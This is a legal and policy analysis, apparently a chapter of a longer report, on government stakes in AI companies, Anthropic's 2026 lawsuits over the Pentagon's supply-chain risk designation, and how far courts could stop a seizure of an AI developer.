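When the government took stakes in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, it was on both sides of the agreement. Their regulator took control of them in September 2008 under a statute Congress had passed that July. The Treasury promised them money in return for preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of their common stock. In August 2012, as the companies were becoming profitable again, the Treasury and the regulator changed the terms so that nearly all of the companies' profits went to the Treasury. Over the next few years, this gave the Treasury well over $100 billion more than the old terms would have.

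Shareholders sued under several legal theories, most of which failed. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the statute allowed the regulator to agree to the change, because it could act in the public interest as well as the companies'. The Court also held that the law protecting the regulator's director from dismissal was unconstitutional, but lower courts found that this did not entitle the shareholders to any money. A separate appeal over takings failed in 2022. In August 2023, however, a jury in Washington found that the 2012 change had breached an implied promise of fair dealing in the shareholders' contracts, and it awarded them $612.4 million. The award was less than 1% of the extra money that the Treasury had received.

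If an AI company gives the government a small stake and later loses control to it, the officials running the company could agree to new terms on its behalf. The original shareholders might then have to rely on any promises in their share documents.

### Proposals for stakes in AI companies

In early June 2026 Trump confirmed that he was considering public stakes in the big AI developers. He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the companies. On 10 June he said he would invite 12 or 15 executives to discuss the idea, and later that month he was still arguing that a stake would make Americans rich, according to Hale (2026) in *'It would make 'em rich'*.

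The idea came partly from OpenAI, which had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. The fund would invest in AI developers and firms that use AI, and could pay the returns to households. Deutscher cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been discussing the idea with White House officials for more than a year. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate the shares. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered 5%, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion.

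To give away a 5% stake, a company has to issue about 5.3 new shares for every 100 that already exist. This shrinks every existing owner's stake by 5%, including those of owners who disagree with the gift.

People disagree about why OpenAI would do this. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) calls the plan a demand by Trump for a cut in return for not attacking the companies. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* suggests that AI firms may want a public fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Both explanations could be true, because a company that fears its government may sincerely offer a share, and officials who know this don't need to threaten it.

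Anthropic was "sitting it out", according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). If the other companies gave shares, Anthropic's refusal would be conspicuous, and it has other disputes with the government. Nobody had announced a federal stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI by early December 2026. Anthropic has listed its shares, so giving some to the government would now also dilute public investors, who could sue its directors.

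Senator Sanders's proposed 50% tax would take ten times as much as OpenAI offered. Trump said that on the economics the two plans "aren't that far apart", but they are very different in law. Sanders's tax would need an act of Congress, and the companies would challenge it as a taking. Trump could accept donated shares without forcing anyone, which would leave the companies little to sue over and make courts less likely to examine the plan.

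Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, calls the legal mechanism for both Trump's and Sanders's plans unclear. An agency might be able to accept OpenAI's shares as a gift, but Trump would still need Congress to approve sending the dividends to households, because federal law requires officials to deposit money they receive in the Treasury.

### The case for taking a share

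Defenders of the stakes point out that the government was already giving companies money. Under the original CHIPS grants, taxpayers would have helped Intel recover and its shareholders would have kept most of the gain. Because the government owned a tenth of the company, the public gained when the stock rose more than sixfold in the ten months after the deal. The economist Mariana Mazzucato argued for years before these deals that a state which pays for risky technology and absorbs the failures should also own part of the successes. AI companies owe a good deal to publicly funded research, and their models learned from text that millions of people wrote without pay.

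Lincicome replies that the gain exists only on paper until the government sells, and that it may not dare to sell in case private investors sell too. Nearly all of the gain comes from Intel, whose stock fell by almost 40% between June and August 2026. Stakes can also lose money. The Treasury lost $10.5 billion on General Motors after a $50 billion rescue that gave it 60.8% of the company, according to the Cato Institute's *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump’s State Corporatism*.

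The defenders' argument is strong when the government, like a venture capitalist, invests money in return for a share at a fair price. It is much weaker for US Steel and Nvidia, where the government contributed only its permission. It also doesn't explain why the public's share should depend on private talks with each company when Congress could tax them all at the same rate. OpenAI might answer that Congress has had years to pass such a tax and hasn't.

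### When a bargain becomes coercion

Lawfare accepts that some companies may be agreeing under duress. Contract law can release a company from an agreement it made because of a wrongful threat that left it no reasonable alternative. But hard bargaining is not duress, and a threat to do something one has a right to do usually isn't either. Trump had a right to block the sale of US Steel if he thought it endangered national security, so the company would have struggled to argue that his condition was wrongful.

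Constitutional law offers a stricter test. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it could have refused. Most of the property cases are about building permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the commission would let a couple build a bigger beach house only if they let the public walk across their land. The Supreme Court held that a condition must serve the same purpose as a refusal would have. Otherwise, it wrote, the condition is "an out-and-out plan of extortion". A 1994 case added that the demand must be roughly proportionate to the harm the building would cause. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court extended both rules to demands for money, and to owners who refuse and lose the permit.

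Suppose Congress requires approval for advanced models, and Larkfield's application is pending. An official mentions that approval would be easier if the public owned 5% of the company. If Larkfield were valued at $300 billion, that stake would be worth $15 billion. Larkfield would say the stake has nothing to do with safety, since Treasury ownership of part of a developer doesn't make its model any less able to help someone build a weapon.

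The government would cite *Monsanto*, in which the Court treated permission to sell a pesticide as a valuable benefit that could carry a condition. Larkfield would answer with the raisin case, *Horne*, in which the Court wrote that selling produce is "not a special governmental benefit that the Government may hold hostage". The justices distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, and a frontier model may be closer to the pesticide. But the condition in *Monsanto* concerned information about the product's hazards, so while the case supports requiring Larkfield to hand over its safety tests, it gives little support for requiring shares.

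A demand for control would be easier to defend than a demand for wealth. If the official asked for a golden share with a veto over dangerous releases, the condition would serve the same purpose as the licence. Larkfield could still argue that a permanent veto is out of proportion to worries about one model. But it would also have to persuade a judge to apply the building-permit cases to company shares, which courts have rarely had the chance to do.

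Larkfield would have a weaker case if it were waiting for a Pentagon contract. No company has a right to sell to the Pentagon, and a buyer can normally set whatever terms it likes. Procurement law helps a little, because an agency must choose between bidders on the criteria it has published. If Larkfield gave the government a 5% stake and won, a rival with a better bid could protest that the shares had decided the award, and would have a stronger complaint than Larkfield.

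Proof would be difficult in either case. Officials rarely write such demands down, and the details of the Intel call came out because Intel's staff took notes and a shareholder sued seven months later. If Larkfield refuses and the official denies its licence, it keeps a claim under *Koontz*, but since the government has taken nothing, it may win only a new decision on its application. By then a competitor could have had a similar model on sale for months. If Larkfield agrees, it can release the model at once, but the government will point to its signature in any later lawsuit. Objecting in writing before signing would help Larkfield show duress, but it would also spoil the goodwill that the shares were meant to secure.

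## What Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon achieved

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal agencies and from every business that works with the military. Anthropic sued in two courts, and by late September it had won in one and lost in the other. The cases are the best evidence so far on whether the law stops a government from pressuring an AI company into giving up what the government isn't allowed to take.

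### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and for most of that time the relationship went well. Judge Rita Lin records in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy let the military use Claude for work that ordinary customers could not, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike on its own. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means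 of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be very grave. He also thought that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, so a promise to obey existing law would not protect Americans enough. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

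The Pentagon's spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But the Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding what the military could do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

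Both positions are reasonable. A military can't plan operations around a supplier that might withhold permission at the last minute, and a company can decline to sell a product for work it thinks the product will do badly. The lawsuits are about the government's other actions. Anthropic would have had little to sue over if the Pentagon had only ended its contract and bought from someone else.

### The ultimatum and the blacklisting

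Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it excludes the product from specified government systems and contracts. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

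At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He called the company "radical left" and "woke", and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google from selling Anthropic computing power, because both companies also supply the military. Anthropic cannot operate without computing power, so the order threatened its survival as well as its government sales.

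Agencies complied quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, the Treasury removed it within a week, and the agency that looks after nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here." Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and told officials to extend the ban to defence contractors' work for the department.

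### Why there were two cases

Hegseth relied on two statutes that use similar names for the danger but define it differently. One of them, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress first drafted in 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it.

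The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) is available to other agencies too. It covers the risk that "any person" may do similar things to an information technology product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Before using it, the head of an agency must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The agency head must also give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but can delay this if national security is urgently at stake.

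Under FASCSA, challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and no other court can hear them. But Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that an appeals court generally cannot hear a new lawsuit about other matters. On 9 March Anthropic therefore filed a petition in the D.C. Circuit against the FASCSA exclusion, and sued in San Francisco over the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

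### The first rulings

Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March against all three measures before her. She called it an "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* noted reports that the administration was obeying the order and letting employees and contractors keep using Claude.

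On 8 April a panel of three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion. They weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology" during an active military conflict. The panel did not decide whether the exclusion was lawful, but it agreed to hear the case quickly. MeriTalk reported that, in the meantime, defence contractors could not use Claude on Pentagon contracts.

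### Lin's final ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims without a trial, because neither side disputed the important facts. The government's only explanation for its actions was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced them. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

By August the government had backed away from most of this. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government did not rebut this. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect, and its remaining argument was that it could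 not trust Anthropic.

Lin found that this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism. Michael's memo complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for speaking on public questions. The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms privately. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

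The government also claimed the extra freedom courts give it to restrict the speech of its employees and contractors. Lin held that this freedom did not apply because the government had used its power as a sovereign rather than its rights under a contract. A customer can stop buying from a company but can't normally order thousands of other companies to stop dealing with it.

She also found that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk, and that the government should have given the company a hearing before acting. Most of the agencies that had followed Trump's order also lost, under a statute that forbids agencies to impose penalties that the law does not authorise. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order itself exceeded his constitutional powers, an argument similar to the one that won the steel companies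 their case in 1952.

Lin thought the government's behaviour contradicted its stated fears. Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security, and officials were still discussing contracts with Anthropic after calling it a danger. The first point is weaker, because a military that depends on a supplier has more to fear if the supplier becomes unreliable. The continued negotiations are harder to explain, because few officials would be "very close" to a deal with a company they expected to sabotage their weapons.

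Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that invoking "national security" must not end a court's review, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to drop a supplier, but it doesn't explain why the housing regulator had to drop it too, or why a company that makes boots for the army should have to stop using Claude to write its invoices.

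### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, both had stressed at the May hearing how unpredictable AI models are, and Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box".

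The result depended largely on the word "manipulate". Katsas held that training Claude to refuse some tasks fits FASCSA's definition because it shapes the product in a way that can deny the Pentagon its use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as having no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". He thought they were irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

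Anthropic's evidence that it had no remote "kill switch" therefore did not change the outcome. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon could not go on using AI systems "trapped in amber". He also pointed out that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. Lin had examined one such incident from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Lin saw this as a supplier helping its customer, while the majority saw refusals as evidence that Claude might not do what the Pentagon needed.

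Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, especially "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means deliberately and deceptively subverting a product. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the defence secretary's demands and risking a designation.

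FASCSA's text gives Katsas some support. "Maliciously" applies to only one item in its list, and Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older statute says "an adversary". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. But the majority's reading of FASCSA has hardly any natural limit. Every frontier AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so each "manipulates" its product in Katsas's sense, and an official would mostly have to explain why the refusals worry him. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's statements describe a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology industry trade association, thinks the decision makes contractors less certain of their position, as the title of its *D.C. Circuit’s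 Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) indicates.

Katsas also accepted that no milder measure would do. He wrote that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than spend time and money examining each contractor's every use of Claude. Lin had found nothing in the record about which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. If wanting a clean break is enough, the requirement to look for a milder measure does little to protect a supplier.

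The majority treated the missing advance notice as a harmless error, because the Pentagon had sent its evidence on 19 March and let Anthropic respond. Hegseth rejected the response on 3 June. The majority reasoned that since Anthropic had failed to persuade him then, it could not show that an earlier chance would have helped. This reasoning makes the notice requirement hard to enforce, since an official who has already announced a "final" decision rarely changes his mind. The majority also rejected the constitutional claim about notice, reasoning that the Pentagon needed to act quickly.

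On free speech, the majority agreed with Lin that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its opinions. The two courts were judging different acts, which may explain some of the disagreement. Lin considered angry public posts and a ban that reached companies with no military use for Claude. The D.C. Circuit considered whether the Pentagon could keep one product out of its own systems, which is closer to a customer's ordinary choice.

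### Where the appeals stand

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, either by the same panel or by all the court's active judges. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth failed to give the notice Congress required. Former security officials, including the former defence secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta, support the request, as does a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

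A majority of the active judges must vote for a rehearing by the full court, and they seldom do. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks they probably will this time, because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Two well-known reversals came in August 2020. In one, the full court held that the House of Representatives could sue to make a former White House lawyer, Don McGahn, testify. In the other, it refused to order a judge to drop the case against Trump's former adviser Michael Flynn, although the Justice Department wanted it dropped. Henderson had sided with the executive on both of the original panels, so her dissent in Anthropic's case carries some extra weight. Still, three reversals in eight years are weak evidence, since the court also lets many rulings for the executive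 stand.

The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also listed the case as ongoing that month. The FASCSA exclusion remains in force while the judges decide.

The government appealed the March injunction in California to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The government was likely to fight the August ruling too, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). No appeals court had overturned that ruling by early December.

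### What Anthropic gained and what it lost

The ruling in the California case stopped the measures that threatened the whole company. Civilian agencies no longer have to obey Trump's order, and military contractors can buy from Anthropic or supply it. Without the ruling, Amazon and Google might have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Anthropic is still excluded from the Pentagon's own systems and from contractors' work for it. In practice the exclusion may reach further, because a contractor that uses Claude for both military and civilian work may find it simpler to drop the product than to prove it has kept the two apart. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

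Anthropic told Lin that, if all the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It put the total loss for 2026 at several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had raised concerns with it about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic needed to show harm when it made these forecasts. They also covered the wider measures that Lin blocked in March, so they do not measure what the FASCSA exclusion alone has cost.

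Anthropic held a record public offering in November with the exclusion still in force, so investors were willing to accept whatever it cost the company. A smaller company that depended on military customers might not have lasted until August. If Larkfield earned half its revenue from defence contractors, even the part of the blacklisting that the courts left in place could ruin it.

The government also still wanted Anthropic's models. On 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit's first ruling, Anthropic announced a programme that would use its new Mythos model to find and fix security flaws. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks about working together. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos. The White House budget office was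 reportedly preparing rules for other agencies to use it. The government's need for the product may have protected Anthropic as much as the injunction did, although a strong enough need would also give the government a motive to take it.

The Pentagon did not get the contract term it wanted, and Anthropic had still not given up its two exclusions when the D.C. Circuit ruled seven months after the ultimatum. But other AI companies have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses, and Henderson's warning about Anthropic's replacement applies to all of them. An official who wants Larkfield to remove a restriction can mention FASCSA in a phone call without signing a designation.

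### What the cases imply for a seizure

The government refused to buy from Anthropic and tried to stop others from dealing with it, but it did not take the company's property. Courts give officials wide discretion over what to buy, especially when the military is fighting, and FASCSA expressly allows them to exclude suppliers. A president who sent marshals to copy Claude's weights would have no such statute to rely on and would have to overcome *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case. The D.C. Circuit's deference on contracts is therefore weak evidence that the same judges would accept a seizure.

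The ruling is stronger evidence of how the judges might read a statute that does mention seizure. Katsas took the broadest reasonable meaning of a general word and accepted the Pentagon's judgement about the risk. If a future court read "facility" or "articles" in the old wartime statutes as broadly, it could find that Congress had already authorised officials to take over a data centre. Lin read the statute in her case far more strictly, so Larkfield's prospects would depend partly on which court Congress had chosen to hear the case.

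Lin's ruling offers Larkfield a defence that does not depend on property. If officials seized the company after it had criticised them, it could argue that the seizure was retaliation for its speech, and a court could block the seizure on that ground even if a statute authorised it. The defence works best when officials reveal their motive. Trump and Hegseth published their anger before anyone had written down a security reason, and Lin relied on their words throughout. Officials who wrote a detailed risk assessment first and kept quiet in public would leave much less evidence of their motive.

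Of the threats made in this dispute, using the Defense Production Act was the closest to seizure, but Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead. Neither court therefore had to decide whether the Act would have let him demand Claude without its restrictions.

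## Whether courts act in time and are obeyed

In March 2026 Anthropic asked two courts for emergency relief. Both accepted that it would suffer irreparable harm, but only one granted the request. A company facing seizure would have to make the same kind of request, because copying a model may take only hours and a lawsuit over it can take years.

### Getting an emergency order

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, which is harm that a later ruling or payment could not put right. It must also show that the balance of harms between the two sides favours the plaintiff and that the order is in the public interest. Judges treat these last two requirements as one when the government is the defendant.

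In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar off southern California because sonar can injure whales. The Court assumed the whales would suffer irreparable harm but still lifted the two restrictions the Navy had challenged, because it gave more weight to officers' statements that realistic training was essential. It did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law. A court can therefore refuse an injunction on national security grounds alone, even when the plaintiff has a good case.

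The D.C. Circuit reasoned in much the same way on 8 April when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. The law firm Jones Walker says courts apply a similar test to such requests but set a higher bar. The judges agreed that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but cited its chief executive's statements to downplay it. Amodei had written publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. He had also told employees that the public saw the company as heroes and that its app was second in the app store. The judges weighed this harm against the burden of making the military keep an unwanted supplier during a war.

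Larkfield would have a better argument about that burden, because an order against a seizure would not force the army to work with anyone. But it might have more trouble proving irreparable harm. The D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's financial losses as irreparable only because the company could not recover them from the government. An owner can sue for compensation when the government takes its property, so officials would argue that money could repair Larkfield's loss. Larkfield would reply that no payment can make a secret model secret again. That reply is strong if the seizure was unlawful, but under *Monsanto* it would not stop a seizure that Congress had authorised.

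A judge can also issue a temporary restraining order within hours, before hearing the other side. An order issued this way lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for up to another 14. This is probably the only legal remedy fast enough to prevent copying. It works only if Larkfield knows that officials are coming, because marshals who arrive unannounced at night may finish copying before its lawyers find a judge.

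### Deference and secret evidence

Judicial deference means that courts accept the government's judgement on matters such as national security. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit cited *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), a case about a ban on entry to the United States from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. The challengers pointed to Trump's campaign promise to keep Muslims out, and lower courts blocked the ban. The Supreme Court lifted the injunction by five votes to four, asking little more than whether the ban could plausibly serve national security. It noted that several agencies had reviewed the countries' vetting before Trump imposed the ban. The ruling largely ended the challenge.

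Courts have long given presidents unusual freedom over the admission of foreigners, so they should scrutinise the government more closely when a company is defending its own property in America. How closely may depend on the judge. Judge Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, accepted that the government is owed deference on national security but wrote that the "empty invocation" of national security is "not a blank check". Judge Katsas was more willing to accept the Pentagon's fears. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. Few judges would feel able to contradict such a prediction about new technology.

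The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. The head of the department concerned must claim it personally. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report from the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash, although no judge had read the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment on board.

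*General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) is closer to an AI company's situation. In 1991 the Navy cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft, accused its two contractors of falling behind, and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The contractors blamed the government for not sharing what it already knew about stealth technology. The government replied that a court could not examine this defence without exposing military secrets. The Supreme Court unanimously decided to leave both sides where they had stood before the lawsuit. The contractors kept the $1.35 billion but could not collect the further $1.2 billion they claimed. They settled with the government 23 years after the cancellation, in 2014.

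If officials had already copied Larkfield's weights, a court that left both sides where they stood would let the government keep the copy. Larkfield could argue that the contractors accepted the risk of secrecy when they signed a classified contract, whereas it had signed nothing. Its staff could also testify that marshals came and what they took. But Larkfield would need the government's evidence to prove how officials had used the model, and the privilege could keep that evidence out of court.

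### How long courts take

The table counts days from the government's act. For AIG, it counts from the day the board accepted the 2008 rescue loan, which Starr International challenged.

| Government act | First court order | Final or latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 8 April 1952 | 1 day (emergency order refused); 22 days (injunction, suspended the same day) | 55 days (Supreme Court) |
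| Trump's and Hegseth's orders against Anthropic, 27 February 2026 | 27 days (injunction) | 181 days (district court) |
| Anthropic's exclusion under the 2018 supply-chain law, 3 March 2026 | 36 days (suspension refused) | 206 days (appeals court; rehearing request pending) |
| AIG rescue, 16 September 2008 | 1,385 days (part of the lawsuit allowed to continue) | 3,157 days (appeals court) |

The AIG case was slow partly because Starr waited until November 2011 to sue and wanted money rather than an urgent order. The steel companies had lawyers in court the morning after the seizure, and the Supreme Court took their case before the appeals court had ruled. Judges can therefore be quick when a whole industry is at stake and the parties agree on most of the facts. Even the injunction that Anthropic won after 27 days took effect a week later, because Lin gave the government time to ask the appeals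 court to suspend it.

AI capabilities can change a good deal in that time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI's "time horizon" doubles about every 110 days on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. At that rate of growth, it would increase by about 40% during a case as quick as the steel seizure, and would more than triple in the 181 days before Lin's final ruling.

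If the government kept Larkfield out of its own data centres for six months, rivals' models might be able to handle tasks three times as long by the time the company returned, and the model it won back would be outdated. The government's copy would age just as fast, though, and officials might not be able to improve it without Larkfield's researchers. The delay would matter less to officials if they needed the model only once, for example to attack an enemy's network.

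But a model that handles tasks three times as long isn't necessarily three times as valuable or dangerous. The time horizon also leaves out much of what a company does. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Extending the trend over the length of the AIG litigation would multiply the time horizon more than 400 million times, which is better evidence that extending trends is risky than that courts are slow. The doubling time also has no bearing on the theft of a secret, because a court can be too late to stop that however fast AI is improving.

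### What a court can undo

A judge who ruled against a seizure could order the government to return Larkfield's shares and buildings and reinstate the old directors. Anything the government's directors had done in the meantime would be harder to reverse, especially if they had signed contracts with outsiders or released a model to the public.

A judge could also order officials to destroy their copies of the weights and stop using the model, and appoint an expert to inspect their computers. Officials who lied about complying would risk prosecution. None of this could prove that every copy was gone, particularly if the army had already passed the files to contractors. Larkfield's training methods would be even harder to recover, because government engineers who had read its notes would still know them.

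Courts also do not order people to return to their jobs, and rivals would have been recruiting Larkfield's staff throughout the lawsuit. If 300 of its 900 employees had left by the time it won, the company would get back all its buildings but only two-thirds of its staff.

Larkfield's lawyers might therefore do best to ask at the first hearing only for an order that no copy of the weights leave the building until the court has ruled. A judge who was afraid to halt a military operation might still grant that. The order would barely hinder the government if it needed only to run the model, and it would prevent the spread of copies, which a later ruling could not reverse.

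### Whether officials obey

The best evidence on large policy lawsuits is an Associated Press review of court records, *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026). It reports that district judges found the second Trump administration in violation of an order in at least 31 lawsuits during its first 15 months, including suits over mass layoffs, deportations and spending cuts. That is about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration. Legal scholars and former judges told the AP they could recall at most a few violations during the full terms of other recent presidents.

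Accusations of defiance are more common than court findings of it. The Revolving Door Project (2025) cites a July 2025 Washington Post count of 165 cases the administration had lost. In more than a third of them, plaintiffs or others had accused it of defying an order. Some of those accusations may have been wrong. The AP's figure may also be too low, since it includes a violation only if somebody complained and a judge ruled on it.

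The numbers are much larger for immigration detainees who challenge their detention through habeas corpus petitions. In April, Pompilio and Wittes (2026) published the first version of a list kept by the legal website Lawfare, in *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*. *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) reports the total reached by December. In each case, a judge found that the government had not fully followed a specific order, and one case may contain several violations. Lawfare used Anthropic's Claude to help search federal court dockets, and people then checked every case. Some of the increase since April comes from finding older violations. The list includes minor failures, such as missed filing deadlines, as well as cases in which officials kept people in jail after a judge had ordered their release.

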